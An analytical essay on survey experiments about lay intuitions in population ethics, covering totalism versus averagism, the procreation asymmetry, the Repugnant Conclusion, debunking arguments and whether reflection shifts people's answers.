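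A later study, *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics* (Spears 2019), avoids large numbers by asking about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Some versions asked whether the child's good or bad life would count as a moral reason, and others measured degrees. One of these told each participant that the child's life would be at a particular step, chosen at random, on a ladder from 0 to 10. More participants counted the life in favour of having the child when it was better, even near the top of the ladder, which is hard to reconcile with the procreation asymmetry. The share who counted the life as a reason against rose more steeply as lives got worse. This could point to a milder asymmetry, though Spears warns that participants may not have treated the steps as evenly spaced.

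Spears also found a framing effect in the strict sense, with participants who judged the good life before the bad one more likely to answer as the procreation asymmetry predicts. The effect appeared mainly among people who did badly on three trick arithmetic questions, a standard test of whether someone stops to check a tempting answer. Caviola and colleagues randomised the order in Study 2a and found no significant effect.

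Bruers expects answers to depend on which other populations are available. Suppose someone prefers a population of 1,000 people at +100 and 1,000 at +10 to the 1,000 at +100 alone. A third option, 2,000 people at +60, has higher total and average welfare than the mixed population and is more equal. Preferring this option to the mixed population as well means preferring it to the 1,000 at +100, and further steps of the same kind lead towards the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who foresees this may withdraw the first preference. None of the nine experiments offered three populations at once. In *Ethical choice reversals*, Hao and Lewis found that context can reverse choices between the interests of different people or groups. This makes Bruers's prediction plausible, but they did not study population ethics. Such a reversal need not be a mistake, since, as Spears notes, leading defences of the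 procreation asymmetry give up the principle that irrelevant alternatives should not affect a choice.

Participants in Studies 2a and 2b may also have counted what a newcomer does for other people. A child's happiness or misery affects how happy its parents are, so the ratings might not measure the value of the new life itself. When a reader raised this, Caviola replied that the pattern also appeared in the empty world of Study 2b, where there was nobody else to affect. Even a neutral newcomer scored 4.25 there. Caviola allowed that a different question might give different results. Spears had already tried one, telling some participants that the parents, their other children and everyone else would be just as well off whether or not the child was born. This made no difference to their answers.

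## From survey answers to moral conclusions

Even if the answers accurately record what participants thought, they leave open what follows for ethics. Caviola and colleagues call some of the judgements unreasonable, above all the preference for a larger miserable world, but they don't claim that totalism is the more rational principle. They think it "too early to draw any practical ethical implications", yet in the same sentence they suggest that many people, especially after careful reflection, "may be supportive of a broadly totalist position". They add that such a position would give future generations much more weight than they get now.

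These statements are consistent if read literally. One is about what people might come to believe, the other is about what a theory implies, and neither is a claim that the theory is true. A reader who thinks reflective opinion is a guide to morality will still take the passage as support for totalism.

When Caviola presented the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter asked what moral philosophers should infer from it. The commenter was tempted to move towards the popular view, but thought philosophers could reasonably discount answers that looked inconsistent and came from people who didn't know the literature. Caviola replied that the project was mainly descriptive and that working out its moral implications would take a separate project, ideally led by philosophers. He advised against simply accepting lay reactions or basing policy on them, since most people have never thought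 about these questions and their answers depend on framing.

Philosophers might use survey answers in at least three ways. They could treat the answers as evidence about which moral views are true, check whether a view is as intuitive as its defenders say, or look for psychological causes that make some intuitions less trustworthy.

### Lay opinion as evidence about morality

In the extracts that Reinstein published, the anonymous evaluator doubts that the studies can inform "deeply normative issues" and cites the is–ought problem. The problem, usually credited to David Hume, is that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that are only about what is. So "this population is better" doesn't follow from "most participants judged this population better" alone. The answers could still be evidence if we add a premise, such as that judgements which survive careful thought are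 usually right.

Philosophers who appeal to their own intuitions already rely on something like that premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the dominant method in moral and political philosophy is to adjust principles and judgements to each other until they agree. It is harder to decide whose judgements to include, and people who spend a few minutes on an unfamiliar problem are weak candidates.

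*Ethical Theories and Controversial Intuitions* (2023) argues that a theory needs to fit only the intuitions shared by almost everyone who minimally understands the issue. Bare majorities are not enough, because they shift with the political climate, as American opinion on same-sex marriage did. In the paper's survey of 196 MTurk workers, 97% to 99% agreed with elementary claims such as that killing others is sometimes wrong. But 46% did not share the intuition, which W. D. Ross used in his theory of value, that a world where the virtuous are happy and the vicious unhappy is better than the reverse.

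Few of the population results would meet a standard of near-universal agreement. Even in the comparison where strict averagism was most popular, only 40% of participants chose it. But people's intuitions about population ethics differ, so excluding every controversial one would leave little basis for choosing between theories. The standard would also apply to critics of totalism, who could no longer cite the Repugnant Conclusion without showing that almost everyone finds it repugnant.

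### Checking what philosophers call intuitive

Surveys bear more directly on claims about what people find intuitive, because these are claims about people. Philosophers generally consider the intuition of neutrality intuitive, but the ratings of happy newcomers are evidence against that, at least for the Americans who took part.

Another forum reader thought this should lower confidence in views that rest mainly on the intuition. How much it should do so depends on what else supports those views. Caviola and colleagues explain that one can derive neutrality from two principles: an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and it can be better for a person only if that person exists in both of the outcomes compared. A happy person who would otherwise never have existed is in only one of the outcomes, so creating that person makes the outcome no better. Someone who accepts neutrality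 for this reason can no longer claim that it is common sense, but can still rely on the argument from the two principles.

A defender of the intuition could also say that it was always about acts. Goodwin and his co-authors allow that people may consider it forbidden to create an unhappy person, and good but not required to create a happy one. Participants could hold that view and still give the symmetrical ratings found in Studies 2a and 2b.

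The philosopher Antti Kauppinen has a more general objection to experimental philosophy. *Robust intuitions, experimental ethics, and experimental economics*, by Aguiar, Gaitán and Rodríguez-López, describes it as the claim that such experiments cannot identify the robust intuitions that interest philosophers. A version of this objection applies to the nine experiments. Goodwin and his coauthors say that the studies mostly asked people to report beliefs and cannot bear on theories that treat intuitions as something other than beliefs.

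Nobody has yet tested directly whether people reject the Repugnant Conclusion. Caviola and colleagues infer from Study 3c that people would probably reject it, but the least happy population in that study had a happiness level of +50, far above that of a life barely worth living.

Even a clear survey result might settle little. In 2021, 29 scholars, among them Zuber, Venkatesh, Greaves, Spears and Broome, published a joint statement in *Utilitas* titled *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They neither endorse nor oppose the conclusion, and they leave open whether avoiding it counts in a theory's favour. Their reasons differ, as some read the impossibility theorems as strong arguments for accepting the conclusion, while others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning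 for anyone to evaluate the conclusion. The statement quotes Parfit's late admission that it had been a "mistake" to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seem implausible.

Some signatories think the intuition is unreliable. One suggestion is that people wrongly picture a life barely worth living as a bad life. Study 3c gives this some support, since many participants who failed its comprehension check thought the neutral point meant extreme unhappiness.

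### Debunking the averagist answers

Caviola and colleagues take the preference for a larger miserable world in Study 3d as evidence of a flaw in participants' intuitions. The anonymous evaluator instead questions abstract frameworks, saying the result "should give us pause about using these frameworks to guide real policy". In *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, Caviola and Greene ask more generally whether the problem lies in utilitarianism or in us when the theory conflicts with our intuitions.

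The researchers suggest debunking as one way to decide which intuitions to give up. A debunking argument has two premises:

1. A certain psychological process causes people to have the intuition.
2. That process is unreliable on the question at issue.

In a debunking argument, someone claims that an intuition depends on a morally irrelevant factor and concludes that the intuition deserves less trust, unless something else supports it. The psychologist Joshua Greene's best-known example concerns pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would kill five people. Fewer people object to dropping the man with a switch than to pushing him. Greene argues that physical force makes no moral difference, so we should distrust the objection to pushing.

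The philosopher Selim Berker replied that the psychology contributes little to Greene's argument. The argument depends on the judgement that physical force is morally irrelevant, and Greene has to get that from moral intuition like everyone else. Regina Rini added that this judgement has psychological causes too, so a critic can ask whether they are reliable, and so on without end. A debunker can answer that some judgements of irrelevance are more secure than the intuitions they undermine. That seems right, but it means the second premise has to be one that the other side could accept, which for the averagist answers means one that an averagist could accept.

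Goodwin and his co-authors propose three possible causes of the averagist answers. One is that averages are easier to read off than totals. In Study 3c, everyone within a population had the same happiness level, so the average was printed on the page, while participants had to multiply to get the total. An averagist can agree that what is printed on the page has no bearing on which population is better. But the evidence that ease of reading caused the answers is weak, because the researchers did not test or control for ease of inference. Study 3d also fits this explanation badly, because the averagist leaning was no weaker there even though the larger population had two happiness levels and its average was not given. The comparison is loose, though, since the totals differed much less than in Study 3c. A better test would print the totals and leave participants to work out the averages.

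Another possible cause is that people attend to proportions. In an experiment by Daniel Bartels that the paper cites, participants preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900. That looks like a mistake because the second option saves five more people. But calling it a mistake to attend to proportions when comparing populations assumes that the number of happy lives matters in the same way as the number of lives saved, which averagists deny. The two cases differ in that people who aren't rescued die, while nobody loses anything by never having existed.

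The last candidate explanation is that people replace the population with a single life and ask how good it would be to live through that mixture of happiness and suffering. Participants in Studies 1a and 1c required almost the same percentage of happiness in a life as in a population. This is indirect evidence, since someone who deliberately applied one principle to both would give the same answers. The substitution leads to averagism only if people ignore how long the imagined life lasts, because a longer happy life contains more happiness. An averagist might well accept that a population is not a single life, but the same objection applies to totalism. John Rawls criticized classical utilitarianism for applying one person's way of planning a life to a whole society.

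It is also hard to debunk opponents' intuitions without casting doubt on one's own. Caviola and colleagues suggest that evolution made people more alert to suffering because failing to avoid danger could be fatal, whereas missing a benefit rarely was. If so, people may give suffering extra weight because doing so helped our ancestors survive, whether or not suffering matters more. Some of the apparently totalist answers could likewise come from an attachment to humanity's continued existence. *Intuitions, Experiments, and Armchairs* (2014) rejects the broader claim that debunking, disagreement or framing effects justify ignoring intuitions about cases.

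Another kind of debunking targets intuitions about very large numbers. Zuber and colleagues cite Broome, Michael Huemer and Johan Gustafsson for the point that we cannot intuitively grasp such numbers. Huemer adds that we are bad at compounding small amounts, and so may not see that many slightly good lives add up to something very valuable. Theron Pummer replies that some intuitions about such cases have support that doesn't depend on picturing the number. Our poor grasp of large numbers might explain why raising a population from 100,000 to a billion made so little difference in Study 3c, but it cannot explain the averagist answers in Study 3d, where the choice was between 1,000 and 2,000 people.

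### Whether reflection leads to totalism

The suggestion that many people might support totalism after careful thought rests largely on Studies 3c and 3d. The table gives average answers for participants told to answer quickly and follow their gut, and for those told to think hard. Averages above the midpoint of 4 lean towards totalism.

| Study and population | Intuition | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
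| 3c, happy | 3.36 | 3.91 |
| 3c, unhappy | 3.65 | 4.00 |
| 3d, happy | 3.33 | 3.91 |
| 3d, unhappy | 2.73 | 3.03 |

All four averages rose, but none passed the midpoint. For the miserable populations in Study 3d, reflection moved the average only about a quarter of the way to the midpoint, and that change was not statistically significant on its own. In each study, the instruction accounted for about 2% of the variation in answers.

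The individual comparisons are evidence against the idea that thinking harder simply made people less sure and moved their answers towards the middle. The reflection group was more totalist in all 16 comparisons across the two studies, including those where the intuition group was already above 4. The comparisons are not independent, since each participant answered several, but a drift towards the middle would have lowered some of the averages.

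It is less clear that reflection was the cause. Neither study included a group without instructions, so we can't tell how much thinking hard raised the averages and how much hurrying lowered them. The reflection instruction said that participants might end up agreeing or disagreeing with their first reaction, but it also said not to follow that reaction "blindly", which may have hinted that they ought to change it. Caviola wrote on the forum that people tend to revise their opinions after more careful reasoning, but the two instructions went to different people, each of whom made the comparisons once, so neither study could show anyone revising an opinion.

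The difference between men and women in the paper's Study 3c is probably a scoring error. Women averaged 3.52 under intuition and 3.99 under reflection, while men averaged 4.23 and 3.93, which would suggest that reflection made men more averagist. But these figures imply an overall average of about 3.92, whereas the averages for happy and unhappy populations imply 3.73. The two overall averages would agree if the researchers forgot to reverse the scale for unhappy populations when they compared men and women.

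Longer reflection might also lead people to different conclusions. Bruers expects some people to hold the procreation asymmetry more strongly once they see that it can help them avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Participants in Studies 3c and 3d thought about their answers without learning what each theory implies.

### When principles and cases conflict

The general question that followed the comparisons in Study 3d also drew totalist answers, although most answers to the comparisons had leaned against totalism. On a scale from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good), participants gave a mean rating of 4.85 to adding people less happy than the existing average and 3.31 to adding people less unhappy than the existing average.

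Caviola and colleagues conclude that participants rejected the idea of improving a population by adding unhappy people to raise its average happiness. But the researchers told participants only that the new people would be less unhappy than average, not that the average would therefore rise. They also reminded participants that these lives were not worth living. A participant could answer "bad" just because miserable lives are bad, without weighing the two principles against each other.

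Schoenegger and Grodeck (2022), in *Concrete Over Abstract*, studied what people do when they notice such a conflict. In their online experiment, 543 participants endorsed general principles of population ethics and judged particular cases. When the two clashed, participants could withdraw the principle, revise the judgement or leave the conflict unresolved. They were significantly more likely to withdraw the principle than to revise the judgement. In an economics experiment by Andersson, Lambrecht and Miettinen, most people who had the chance to resolve a conflict also gave up the principle.

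If participants in Study 3d behaved in the same way, they would keep their averagist comparisons and drop their totalist generalisation, so this kind of reflection would lead them away from totalism. This prediction is uncertain because the general question in Study 3d was less abstract than a principle such as utilitarianism. Schoenegger and Grodeck also found that fewer people endorsed utilitarian principles when they judged the cases first. In Study 3d, participants always judged the cases first, but their general answers were still totalist.

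Many people may have both intuitions. Knobe argues in *Conflicting Intuitions* that when a thought experiment produces strong intuitions on opposite sides, the conflict is mostly within individuals rather than between them. About three in ten participants in Study 3d gave answers that conflicted in this way.

### Opposite priorities from the same answers

Caviola and colleagues relate their findings to concern for the vast number of people who could live in the future. The Center for Reducing Suffering uses the same experiments to argue for a different priority, preventing futures with huge numbers of miserable beings. Its essay draws mainly on Study 3a, in which the preference for more happy people weakened as populations grew, while the preference for fewer unhappy people strengthened.

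Unhappiness moved the answers about 3.4 times as much as happiness when the choice was between 1,000 and 10,000 people, and about 5 times as much when it was between one billion and ten billion. These rough figures use the ratings of neutral populations as a baseline, to account for a general dislike of large populations. They support the essay's claim that the imbalance grows with size. The essay extrapolates this trend to populations many times larger, but acknowledges that no one has tested these directly.

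It also cites two other surveys. In one, with 14,866 respondents, roughly a third ranked minimising suffering as the most important aim for a future civilisation. In the other, with 99 respondents, about 45% said they would not accept one minute of extreme suffering for any number of extra happy years.

The Center argues that if political institutions represented people's average preferences, they would put preventing the worst futures ahead of creating a very large happy population. This is an argument about democracy, and the Center expressly does not claim that popular support makes the priority right, so the is–ought objection does not apply. The argument is weaker where it treats average ratings of imaginary civilisations as a guide to what citizens want from their governments. When Coleman and colleagues asked participants about a real policy question, they wanted far more resources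 for preventing human extinction.

The two priorities also overlap. A totalist has as much reason to prevent misery as to create an equal amount of happiness, and Caviola and colleagues write that, on the totalist view, vast numbers of unhappy people would be extremely undesirable. The disagreement is over which priority should come first when resources are limited, but none of the nine experiments asked participants to choose between preventing a vast miserable population and securing a vast happy one.
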